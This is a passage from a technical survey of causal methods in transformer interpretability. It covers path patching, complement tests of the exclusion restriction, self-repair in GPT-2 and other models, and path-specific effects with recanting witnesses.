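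An experiment by Merullo and colleagues comes closer to testing the missing step. GPT-2 Medium was given a list of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of one of them. Path patching suggested that three "content gatherer" heads pass information about which object the question refers to on to later heads. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if all of this information goes through these three heads, blocking it there should leave the model guessing among the three colours.

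Blocking the three heads from attending to the question reduced accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Blocking three random heads from the same layers left it at 49.9%. The other heads could still read the question in the first test, so it is much like a complement test, and it suggests that those heads contribute little to getting the colour right. However, the model started only 16 points above chance, and accuracy doesn't reflect logit changes too small to alter an answer.

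### The induction-head experiments

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test a popular explanation of induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared before. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan" because it followed the earlier "N". In the simplest explanation, a previous-token head marks "athan" as the token that came after "N". At the second "N", an induction head in a later layer attends to the token with that mark and copies it.

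Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. One first-layer head looked like a previous-token head, and two second-layer heads looked like induction heads. The simple explanation implies that the induction heads' queries and the values they copy should depend only on the token at the relevant position, and their keys only on the previous-token head. The researchers kept the original text on those routes, replaced it with other random text on every other route into the two heads, and measured how much the loss (the model's prediction error) changed on each token.

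The explanation accounted for 28.2% of the effect. Taken separately, the claim about values scored 64.1%, the one about keys 53.3% and the one about queries 48.7%. The researchers then looked for what they had missed and widened the hypothesis in three stages:

| Routes into the induction heads that keep the original text | Proportion explained |
| --- | --- |
| Those in the simple explanation | 28.2% |
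| Also routes from the same tokens through the other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Also routes from up to three recent tokens, for matching longer sequences | 55.2% |
| Also routes that let one head repeat earlier words without matching a sequence | 73.5% |

This example shows what a complement test can add. Researchers had found a previous-token head and induction heads that behaved as expected, and the connection between them was real, but most of what affected the induction heads' contribution reached them by other routes. Even the widest hypothesis left more than a quarter unexplained. Some improvement at each stage was expected, because a hypothesis that includes every path scores 100% by definition.

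The experiment also tested only the routes through the two induction heads. All other paths kept the original text, so the scores don't show whether the rest of the network performs induction too.

An earlier analysis of a model with the same architecture used causal scrubbing, a more general method that replaces activations wherever a hypothesis implies that the replacement shouldn't matter. The simple explanation recovered 35% of the two heads' contribution to performance. A looser explanation, which let the queries and keys draw on several first-layer heads without restriction, recovered 91%. These figures aren't comparable to the 73.5%, because the causal scrubbing analysis used only tokens after which induction tends to help, and it measured average loss, so improvements on some tokens could offset errors on others.

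### What a null complement test leaves open

Finding no change in a complement test is much better evidence for the exclusion restriction than finding a large path effect, but it can still be misleading.

#### Averages and rare failures

Opposite effects on different prompts can cancel in an average. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows this in synthetic networks whose workings were known in advance. Some wrong hypotheses recovered the full loss because the altered model did better on some inputs and worse on others, and the differences cancelled.

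Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this by averaging the size of the change, regardless of sign. They note that Wang and colleagues' measure of how well the 26-head circuit matches the full model is vulnerable to this problem because it compares two averages.

Even an average of absolute sizes can hide a large effect on a few prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looked for the inputs on which the Mary and John circuit differs most from the full model. The circuit's worst performance was far below its average, and some failures involved romantic contexts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest reporting the maximum unexplained effect when rare failures matter.

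#### Bypasses that cancel

Two bypasses can also cancel on every prompt. Add a component g = z to the toy network and let the output be

Y = 3h + z − g

Changing z on the direct route alone raises Y by 1, and changing g alone lowers it by 1. A complement test changes both, so the effects cancel and Y stays the same. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues feed the same replacement prompt to all the supposedly unimportant paths partly so that paths that cancel like this count as unimportant together. A real network might contain such a pair if a later component erases information that an earlier one wrote.

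The exclusion restriction is true here as a claim about the network's behaviour on these inputs, because the controlled direct effect is zero, but it is false as a claim about the network's connections. The behavioural claim could also fail on other inputs. If g is only half of z on some other kind of prompt, a bypass of 0.5 appears.

#### Prompts and replacement values

Like any patching experiment, a complement test covers only what differs between the two prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number. GPT-2 small continues it with another number 88.1% of the time. When they scrambled the input to one head with random noise, the rate fell to 82.5%. When they instead replaced the head's input with one from a prompt containing a different number, the rate was almost unchanged at 88.0%. They suspect the head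 helps recognise that a number is present, which stays true when one number replaces another. If that head were a bypass, a complement test that swapped numbers would miss this part of its effect.

Wang and colleagues' results for the S-inhibition heads show how much the measured effect can depend on the replacement input. These heads carry information about which name is repeated and where it first appeared. Replacing their output with one from a sentence with random names in the same positions reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Reversing only the position information reduced it to −0.99. A researcher who replaced only the names would miss most of the effect these heads can have on the logit difference.

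#### Redundant routes

Finally, more than one set of paths can pass the test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a network that decides by majority vote among identical components. If there are five components and the hypothesis includes only three, it scores 100% because changing the other two never alters the result, even though those two have the same function as the rest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore say that their score measures whether a set of paths is sufficient, not whether it is complete.

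*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) applies a similar test to factual questions. The researchers passed the original signal along a chosen sequence of layers and replaced the activations of the layers in between with those from a prompt that has a different answer. If the model still gave the original answer, the path was sufficient. The researchers concluded that retrieval is redundant, so finding one sufficient path does not rule out others.

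In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for redundancy. They trained a program to find a small set of connections in GPT-2 that could identify the indirect object with every other connection set to zero, then to find a second set that overlapped with the first as little as possible. Each set contained less than 4% of the network's connections, and with either one, GPT-2 gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 100% of cases. Of the 2,351 connections in either set, only 96 were in both.

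Chen and colleagues show that the network contains two nearly separate sets of connections that can each do the task, but only when everything else is set to zero, which never happens in ordinary use. When they removed either set and kept the rest of the network, accuracy was about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names, even though more than 90% of the other set was still in place. Either the few shared connections are important or the rest of the network interferes, so it is unclear whether the model normally uses both sets. The experiment therefore doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that several mechanisms for the task coexist in the model's normal operation.

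*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) is a good example of how to report such results. In a 10-layer transformer, it found a small set of attention routes that achieved 93.4% accuracy without the others, compared with 99.8% for the full network. The paper describes its search as evidence that these routes are sufficient, not as proof that they are unique or minimal.

### Isolating a path from input to output

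Ordinary path patching also does not separate the paths that leave the receiver. In the last run, the receiver's altered output goes back into the residual stream and affects every later component, so the measured effect combines all the paths that share the link between sender and receiver. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) introduces Isolating Path Effects, a method that follows one path from the input to the logits.

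For a path that runs from component A to B to C, they start with the change in A's output when the prompt changes. They add that change to B's normal input and calculate how much B's output would differ:

change in B = B(normal input + change in A) − B(normal input)

They repeat the calculation for C, using only the change in B, then add the change in C to the residual stream just before the logits. The rest of the network never receives the altered values. A variant removes A's contribution instead of replacing it with one from another prompt.

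A path's effect is then no longer mixed with the effects of its neighbours, but the experiment still tests only the path the researcher chose. Testing the exclusion restriction this way would require checking every path that avoids the mediator, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the network. Brunello and colleagues therefore search backwards from the logits and extend only partial paths whose effect exceeds a threshold. They assume that an extended path never has a larger effect than the partial path it came from. This assumption could cause the search to miss bypasses, because two extensions with large opposite effects could cancel out, making the partial path look unimportant, and the search would drop both.

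On the Mary and John task, the method recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of the connections. Brunello and colleagues also tested it on a benchmark that measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, where 0 is best. On GPT-2 small, the version that replaces signals scored 0.02, level with the best method in their comparison, while random circuits scored 0.75. On the same task in the deeper Qwen2.5 model, it scored 0.57, not much better than random circuits at 0.72. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search considered too few paths in the larger network. If so, this kind of search would be a poor way to show that a large model has no bypass.

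### Stating the assumption

Lin and Liu argue that researchers should at least state such assumptions. They point out that measuring a patching effect does not test pathway exclusivity, because the effect could run through normally dormant circuits. It also does not test "circuit completeness", their name for the assumption that the chosen components account for every causal pathway. This assumption is close to the exclusion restriction.

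Lin and Liu's two audits are limited evidence that papers leave their identification assumptions unstated. These are the conditions under which an experiment supports a causal claim. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers in the main audit by hand, and one person coded them. In the second audit, none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, but the coders read abstracts, which would rarely show such a section. The two coders agreed on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions for just 57% of the papers. Depending on how they resolve the coders' disagreements, Lin and Liu count 19 to 26 of the 30 papers as treating a performance measure as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions behind it.

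Researchers can also address the problem without giving it a dedicated section. Wang and colleagues introduced their search for counterexamples with the case of a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough on its own. This contradicts Lin and Liu's claim that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the concern about parallel pathways.

The proposal itself does not depend on the audit. Lin and Liu ask authors to:

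1. say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim
2. name the strategy that supports it
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each
4. test each core assumption, show how the results would change without it, or say what finding would count against it
5. discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu answer three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They reply that the rules apply only to papers that use causal language. The second is that formal disclosure is premature. They reply that authors need to state only what their experiments already assume. The third is that the new sections would become boilerplate. They want reviewers to distinguish serious assumptions and tests from a perfunctory checklist.

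The most serious of these worries is probably that the disclosures will become boilerplate, since economists routinely state their exclusion restrictions and still disagree about whether to believe them. Interpretability researchers can ask for more than a statement because they can run the complement test. For the S-inhibition heads, a useful disclosure would report how much the logit difference still changes when the name movers' queries stay fixed, along with the sentences and replacement values used to measure it.

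## How the residual stream opens other routes

Suppose a researcher runs that test on an S-inhibition head in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, and the logit difference still changes while the name movers' queries stay fixed. The head's output can affect the logits by many other routes. The model's layers are numbered 0 to 11, so the output becomes part of the input to 48 later attention heads, five MLPs and the unembedding. Each attention head uses that input three times, for its queries, keys and values. The output can therefore enter later computations at 150 places, and the name movers' queries are three of them.

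### From one write to the logits

The shortest bypass goes straight to the unembedding. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measure it as a direct effect, the change in the output when one component changes and all the others keep their original values. For the logit of a single token,

direct effect = (new output − old output) · w / σ

where w is the direction in the residual stream that raises the token's logit and σ is the scale factor of the final normalisation, kept at its original value. For a difference between two logits, w is the difference between their directions. An S-inhibition head mainly steers the attention of later heads, but any part of its output that lies along w moves the logits whatever the name movers do. This direct effect is narrower than the controlled direct effect, which fixes only the mediator and so counts every bypass.

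Other bypasses run through later MLPs and heads. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studies how the model completes a range of years so that the end comes after the start. In one experiment, the researchers patched two paths together. Both ran from attention layer 10 into MLP 10, but one then went straight to the logits and the other went through MLP 11 first. On the Mary and John task, the model still did well when Wang and colleagues disabled any single MLP after the first layer, but it failed when they disabled all of them. Testing MLPs one at a time could therefore miss a bypass that several of them carry together.

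A head's query, key and value inputs also need to be considered separately, because an effect on the name movers need not come through their queries. Wang and colleagues set the values aside because these heads seem to copy whatever they attend to, and the keys aside because "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to hold much information about the task. Both arguments are reasonable, but they aren't experimental tests. An S-inhibition head's write at "to" also changes the keys and values that the name movers compute there, and a position can attend to itself. If a name mover at "to" attends to that position at all, the signal can enter through its values even when its query stays fixed.

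Attention also moves signals between positions. The information that "John" is a repeated name starts at the second "John", where the duplicate token heads and induction heads write it, and the S-inhibition heads carry it to "to". When Wang and colleagues altered the position information in the output of those earlier heads, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they altered the S-inhibition heads. This shows where the signal comes from, but it doesn't show that only the S-inhibition heads carry it. Any later head can copy it from the second "John" directly to "to", or to "gave" or "drink", from which still later heads can copy it to "to".

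### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream before every block, so changing one write to the stream also changes how strongly every later component receives all the other writes. This happens even if the later component's weights ignore the direction that changed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work this out for a head with nothing after it except the final normalisation. If S and S′ are the scale factors before and after the change, then

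change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

The first term is the bypass. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, and disabling the head removes a direct effect of 0.5 and shrinks the residual stream so that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then +0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The same formula holds for the difference between two logits, but if that difference is 3.5, the first term is only 0.07. Measuring a logit difference therefore avoids much of this effect at the final step, but not the effect of rescaling before earlier blocks.

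The stream usually does shrink, because components' outputs tend to point in the same direction as the rest of the sum. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect. S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% with its average output, and on all of them with zeros.

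Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across several models, normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. The figure is rough because the raw percentages were too extreme to average, so they capped each one between 0 and 100%. They treat the result as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement. They also give 30% as normalisation's share of all the compensation that follows the loss of a head, which is a different quantity.

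### Counting the paths

To trace a path through one layer of GPT-2 small, pick one of the 12 heads or skip attention, which gives 13 choices. Then go through the MLP or skip it, which gives 2. That makes 26 combinations per layer, and over 12 layers

26¹² ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁶ paths

The count ignores token positions and the separate inputs of each head, both of which would raise it.

An S-inhibition head in layer 7 has 2 × 26⁴ = 913,952 paths to the logits, and 713,856 of them (78%) avoid all three name movers. The exclusion restriction requires that changing the signal on those 713,856 paths together has no effect.

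Most of these paths probably carry very little of the effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that in residual networks a small set of fairly short paths often contributes most of the effect, and only 11,455 of GPT-2 small's paths run through two components or fewer. However, McGrath and colleagues trace the finding about short paths to work on image classifiers, so it may not apply to language models.

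Nor do the effects of the paths simply add up. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, divide each layer of GPT-2 small into the same 26 options and find that they need correction terms to recover the model's output. If a is what attention adds to the input x, then

MLP(a + x) = MLP(a) + MLP(x) + correction

The correction belongs to neither path alone, so a researcher cannot measure each path separately and expect the sum to equal the total effect.

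### The mediator that blocks every route

In a single forward pass, the whole residual stream after some layer, at every token position, is certain to block every route because later layers have no other input. If x is this whole state, F stands for all the later layers and Z lies in an earlier one, then

Y(z, x) = F(x)

The instrument no longer appears in the equation, so the controlled direct effect is exactly zero for every prompt and every set of weights. Normalisation doesn't change this, because the model computes the later scale factors from x as well.

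Before the last attention block, the mediator has to include every position. If a researcher fixes only the last position after layer 8, heads in layers 9 to 11 can still bring in the instrument's effect from earlier positions. After the last attention block, information no longer moves between positions, so the vector at the last position is enough.

But the whole state is a very large mediator. The Mary and John sentence has 14 tokens and GPT-2 small's vectors have 768 entries, so the full state contains 10,752 numbers, while the name movers' queries at the last position contain only 192. The full state mediates every behaviour the model has, including this one. Leaving out positions, heads or directions within a component makes the claim more informative, but each omission might let some of the effect bypass the mediator.

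Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit in which a much smaller mediator is enough. To complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", one head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a single neuron combines the two words. Restoring that neuron's activation in a corrupted run restores the answer. Every route to the answer passes through the neuron, but only because the example stipulates that nothing outside this circuit affects the answer.

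### Generated text

Even the whole state after one layer can fail as a mediator when the outcome spans several tokens. A model generates text with one forward pass per token, and the software normally caches the keys and values each layer computed for earlier tokens.

Suppose a researcher injects a vector after layer 3 while the model processes the prompt, then resets the whole residual stream after layer 8 to its clean value in the same pass. The injection doesn't affect the first new token. But layers 4 to 8 computed their keys and values from the altered stream, and these remain in the cache. In the next pass, the heads in those layers attend to them, so the injection can affect the second token.

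The generated text is another bypass. If the injection makes the model write "bread" before the researcher resets anything, the word stays in the text, and later passes process it from the first layer up. To block both routes, the researcher would have to hold the state after layer 8 at its clean value in every pass and at every position, including those of new tokens.

### Self-repair

Some routes change strength when a researcher disables a component. In self-repair, changes in later components' output offset the loss of an earlier component. Researchers usually discover self-repair through ablation, replacing a component's output with zeros, an average, or its output on unrelated text.

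#### The backup heads

Wang and colleagues found self-repair while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated the three they had identified all at once and, to their surprise, the model still did the task. They repeated their path patching from each head to the logits in the ablated model and found other heads that now affected the logits directly. They called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation. The rest were more varied; two, for example, attended equally to both names and copied both.

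Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backups take over. Ablating the name movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also froze the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is about half of the 1.11 the backups had added, so other components probably compensated for the freeze.

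Other heads besides the backups are involved. Gong and colleagues developed a method that ranks heads by how much more the output depends on them once the name movers are removed. Freezing the top eight heads in this ranking caused a drop of 0.90. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to the two negative name movers. These heads push down the name that the name movers promote, so when the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the negative heads push it down less.

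#### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how each later layer's direct effect on the top answer changed. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more, which they named the Hydra effect. Some later MLPs that had been suppressing the top answer also suppressed it less.

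In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from the MLPs.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy network whose output is X plus the contribution of a second component. When X is 1 in the intact network:

| Second component | Output when X = 1 | Output when X is set to 0 |
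| --- | --- | --- |
| Erases X | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Backs up X | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Ablating X leaves the output unchanged in both rows, even though X has a direct effect of 1.

#### Why it happens

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair in GPT-2 came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

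Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary training text, ablating one head at a time in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They found it in many later layers, but the amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Besides normalisation, they found that small sets of MLP neurons contribute. These neurons normally cancel part of a head's output, and they cancel less when the head is ablated. In Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons differed between prompts, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have one simple explanation.

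They also suggest that layers gradually refine a prediction, so several heads can do the same job and the earliest one to do it leaves less for the others to do. When they fed the name movers' input to the backup heads, the backup heads began copying names, which supports this idea. They also report that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired, which counts against it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is a single explanation after all: the compensating components are already at work in the intact model. They tested Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried over half of the preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their normal value (λ = 1) to their value on a matched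 statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1). At each step they measured how much selected later components contributed to the right answer, and fitted

contribution = own part + γλ

Most components responded gradually, whereas a backup that switches on only in an emergency would stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative, meaning the component counteracted the main neurons. One Gemma neuron went from −1.42 to +0.47 on true statements as the main neurons moved from one end of the range to the other.

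There is good evidence that the response is gradual, but a straight line only approximates it. A curve predicted the intermediate steps better, and the responses levelled off outside this range. Ahmad and colleagues chose components that write words related to truth or falsity, so the proportion of negative slopes may differ for other components.

They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small's Mary and John circuit. Seven of the ten heads they could test responded in this way, all with negative slopes, and one of the two negative name movers had by far the strongest response. Gong and colleagues' result also fits this pattern, since the backups contributed 0.57 before anyone ablated the name movers.

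Normalisation mattered less in these experiments than in Rushing and Nanda's. In the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, it explained at most 4.5% of the change in the strongest compensating components. Ahmad and colleagues swapped the neurons' values instead of deleting them, and a swap need not shrink the residual stream. They still recommend controlling for normalisation in experiments that delete a component. When Gong and colleagues did so, the backups' effect still grew about 80% as much as it had without the control.

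The search method of Gong and colleagues also gives some evidence from eight models outside the GPT-2 family. In these models, adding the heads it selected to an incomplete induction circuit worked better than adding random heads. The selected heads worked better than the model's next-strongest induction heads, a harder comparison, in only five of the eight.

### How self-repair distorts a test of exclusion

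Self-repair violates the exclusion restriction when the backup depends directly on the instrument as well as on the mediator. If the instrument affects only the mediator, and the backup responds only to the mediator, the whole effect still passes through the mediator. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads' output is available to the backup name movers, which must select between the same two names as the name movers.

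Suppose the output is Y = x + b, where the backup b equals z if x is 0 and is 0 otherwise. Raising z from 0 to 1 raises Y by 1 when x is held at 0, but has no effect when x is held at 1. A researcher who ablates the name movers and then changes the S-inhibition heads may therefore find a bypass that carries no signal in an ordinary run, which is the dormant circuit that Lin and Liu warn about.

Testing components one by one in the intact model would not reveal this backup either. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that does nothing. The two differ only after the researcher removes the primary component.

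Self-repair can also make an active route look unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda note that if backups restore 70% of a component's effect, the remaining 30% is usually still visible. That may be enough to decide whether a component belongs in a circuit, but the exclusion restriction depends on the size of the bypass. If a bypass carries 10% of the total effect and later components offset 70% of it, the measured effect is 3%, which passes a test with a 5% tolerance.

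Whether 3% or 10% is the right figure depends on when the compensating components offset the bypass. If they respond the same way to ordinary changes between prompts, as Ahmad and colleagues' results suggest, the bypass's real effect on the output is 3%. If they respond only because the patch is unusual, the real effect is 10% and the test missed most of it.

### What freezing fixes

Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing normalisation during an ablation, or using path patching, which freezes other components too. This isolates what a route carries by itself, but it puts the model in a state that it would not reach without intervention. Suppose component P adds 1 to a logit and a later component N responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing P lowers the logit by 0.3 if N can respond (P's total effect) and by 1 if N is frozen (P's direct effect).

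A frozen component also cannot carry a bypass, so when path patching freezes the other heads, the absence of an effect through them is a result of the design rather than a finding. A complement test should freeze only the mediator.

Fixing one component can also change how another responds. In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues found that one negative name mover responded only weakly to changes in the name movers. The response nearly quadrupled when they also set the other negative name mover to its swapped value.

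Setting the mediator to values it takes on real prompts helps avoid activating dormant routes. Average values are not always safe. Ahmad and colleagues found that one name mover's average fell outside the range between its values on the two matched sentences in 40% of pairs, compared with 8% for another. Using the value from the matched sentence avoids this, although the activations in the rest of the network still come from a different prompt.

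## When the effects of two routes depend on each other

A complement test is harder to run and interpret when the routes are not independent. A single component may lie on both the route through the mediator and a bypass, so the test would require it to send a different value along each. A bypass may also have an effect only when the mediator is in a particular state, so the result depends on the state in which the researcher holds the mediator.

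### The recanting witness

In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) asked when a controlled experiment can measure an effect along only some of its paths. Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches do not.

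Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics as though they had never had AZT. On its direct path to survival, pneumonia must then have the value that AZT gives it, but on the path through antibiotics it must have the value it would have had without AZT. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who changes their story. A recanting witness is any variable that the instrument affects along the target route and that affects the outcome both by that route and by one the researcher wants to exclude. Headaches are not a recanting witness because they affect survival only through painkillers, so an experiment can answer the same question about painkillers.

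To answer the question about antibiotics, the researcher would have to know whether each patient would get pneumonia with AZT and whether the same patient would get it without. A trial reveals only one of the two. Avin and colleagues prove that no larger or better trial would help, using two imaginary populations with three equally common types of people. The table shows the witness, which is either 0 or 1, without and with the treatment:

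| Type of person | Population 1 | Population 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| B | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| C | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In both populations, the witness is 1 in two thirds of untreated people and one third of treated people, so every possible experiment gives the same results in both. But the treatment changes the witness for everyone in population 1 and for only a third of people in population 2. The outcome rates can therefore differ when one path carries the untreated value and the other carries the treated value. For example, if the outcome always occurs when either value is 1 and occurs half the time when both are 0, it occurs in everyone in population 1 but in only five sixths of population 2.

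Statisticians often handle missing information of this kind with a "cross-world" independence assumption, which concerns how a person's mediator under one treatment relates to the same person's outcome under another. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, describe it as hard to verify and hard to justify from background knowledge. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that no physical experiment can ensure it. Even this assumption doesn't solve the problem of the recanting witness. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) explains that the affected quantities can't be identified without stronger assumptions, and studies a substitute for those quantities.

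### Why a network is different

Recanting witnesses are common in transformers. Suppose the instrument is an S-inhibition head in layer 7 and the mediator is the name movers' queries. The instrument can affect the queries through an S-inhibition head in layer 8, but that head's output also goes to the negative name movers and the unembedding. Isolating the effect through the queries would require sending the layer 8 head's altered output to the queries and its original output everywhere else.

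A program can do this by computing the layer 8 head's output under both conditions and giving each later component whichever version the experiment requires. Statisticians call this an edge intervention, where an edge is a direct connection between two variables. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) defines it as a choice of value for each edge, so two edges from the same variable can carry different values. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues achieve the same result by giving every path its own copy of each component.

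*Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (2026) uses a small example to show what edge interventions add. One program computes x(y + z) and another computes xy + xz, so their outputs agree for any values of x, y and z. With x = 2, y = 3 and z = 4, both give 14. But the second program uses x in two places, and changing it to 5 only where it multiplies y gives 15 + 8 = 23. The first program uses x only once, to multiply the sum y + z, so changing it to 5 there gives 35.

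Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, explain that researchers generally cannot test assumptions about how one unit behaves under two conflicting treatments. They mention logic gates in a digital circuit as a possible exception. A transformer running a fixed prompt is similar because it repeats the same computation exactly. If the people in the table were prompts, a researcher could run each one with and without the treatment and see which population they belonged to.

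For ordinary experiments, Avin and colleagues point out that a recanting witness causes no problem in a linear model, where the effect along one path is the same whatever happens on the others. Transformers are not linear, so although a researcher can measure the effect of any route, the result may change with the state of the other routes.

### The four-run decomposition

To see how this works, add a term to the toy network in which the two routes multiply each other:

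h = 2z

Y = 3h + z + 0.5hz

Without intervention, h is 0 when z is 0 and 2 when z is 1. Overwriting both gives four runs:

| | h = 0 | h = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| z = 0 | Y = 0 | Y = 6 |
| z = 1 | Y = 1 | Y = 8 |

Write h₀ and h₁ for the two natural values of the mediator. Then

total effect = Y(1, h₁) − Y(0, h₀) = 8

pure indirect effect = Y(0, h₁) − Y(0, h₀) = 6

pure direct effect = Y(1, h₀) − Y(0, h₀) = 1

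The pure indirect effect is the change when only the mediator moves. The pure direct effect, when only the bypass moves, is the same as the natural direct effect defined earlier. Subtracting both from the total leaves the interaction effect:

interaction = Y(1, h₁) − Y(1, h₀) − Y(0, h₁) + Y(0, h₀) = 8 − 1 − 6 + 0 = 1

So 8 = 6 + 1 + 1. The last unit appears only when the mediator and the bypass change together.

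Grouping the terms differently shows what this means for the exclusion restriction:

interaction = [Y(1, h₁) − Y(0, h₁)] − [Y(1, h₀) − Y(0, h₀)] = 2 − 1

The interaction is the controlled direct effect with h held at 2 minus the controlled direct effect with h held at 0. Exclusion requires both controlled direct effects to be zero. The one at h = 0 is the pure direct effect, and the one at h = 2 is the pure direct effect plus the interaction, so exclusion holds at these values only if the pure direct effect and the interaction are both zero.

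The path through h can account for the whole total effect even when z also affects Y directly, which violates the exclusion restriction. If Y = 3h + z − 0.5hz, the total effect and the pure indirect effect are both 6, because an interaction of −1 cancels the direct effect of 1, which is the increase in Y when z changes and h is held at 0.

The four runs also don't cover other values of the mediator. If Y = 3h + zh(2 − h), z has no effect when h is held at 0 or 2, but it adds 1 when h is held at 1. A researcher who wants to claim exclusion over a range has to test values inside it. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a finer breakdown that compares the pure direct effect with the controlled direct effect at any chosen level of the mediator. In the network with the 0.5hz term, holding h at 1 gives a controlled direct effect of 1.5. Subtracting this from the pure direct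 effect of 1 gives −0.5, which is called the reference interaction.

### Gated bypasses

A bypass can also be invisible at one value of the mediator. Remove the separate z term from the network:

Y = 3h + 0.5hz

Changing z from 0 to 1 has no effect on Y when h is held at 0, but raises Y from 6 to 7 when h is held at 2. This is a gated bypass, meaning the mediator determines whether the bypass has any effect.

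If z is 0 in the original run, the usual complement test fixes h at 0, and exclusion appears to hold. Swapping the two prompts fixes h at 2 and reveals a bypass equal to a seventh of the total effect. Researchers should therefore run the test in both directions, which takes only the four runs above.

Attention heads are a likely source of such products, because they multiply attention weights by values. Suppose the mediator is a head's query and the instrument also changes the same head's values. The effect of that change then depends on where the query directs the head's attention.

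The interaction between two routes can account for the entire effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie about a drug that activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the pure direct and indirect effects are both zero, but the total effect is not.

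In a case like this, blocking the mediator would abolish the effect, even though the effect does not pass entirely through the mediator. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, give a medical example. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. If the reflux stops, the damage can heal before cancer develops. In their simplified account, inflammation is necessary for the cancer, but it causes cancer only while the reflux continues. The exclusion restriction fails because reflux still makes a difference among people whose oesophagus is inflamed. Ikram and VanderWeele contrast this with radiation that permanently damages the gonads, where the damage is enough to cause infertility even after the exposure ends.

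A gated bypass distorts the instrumental-variable ratio less than an ordinary one. In the gated network the ratio is 7/2 = 3.5, which is the true effect of one unit of h when z is 1, but not when z is 0, where the effect is 3. With the separate z term restored, the ratio is 8/2 = 4, which is wrong for both values of z.

Logic gates show the range of possibilities. In the next table, the mediator and the bypass are each either 0 or 1:

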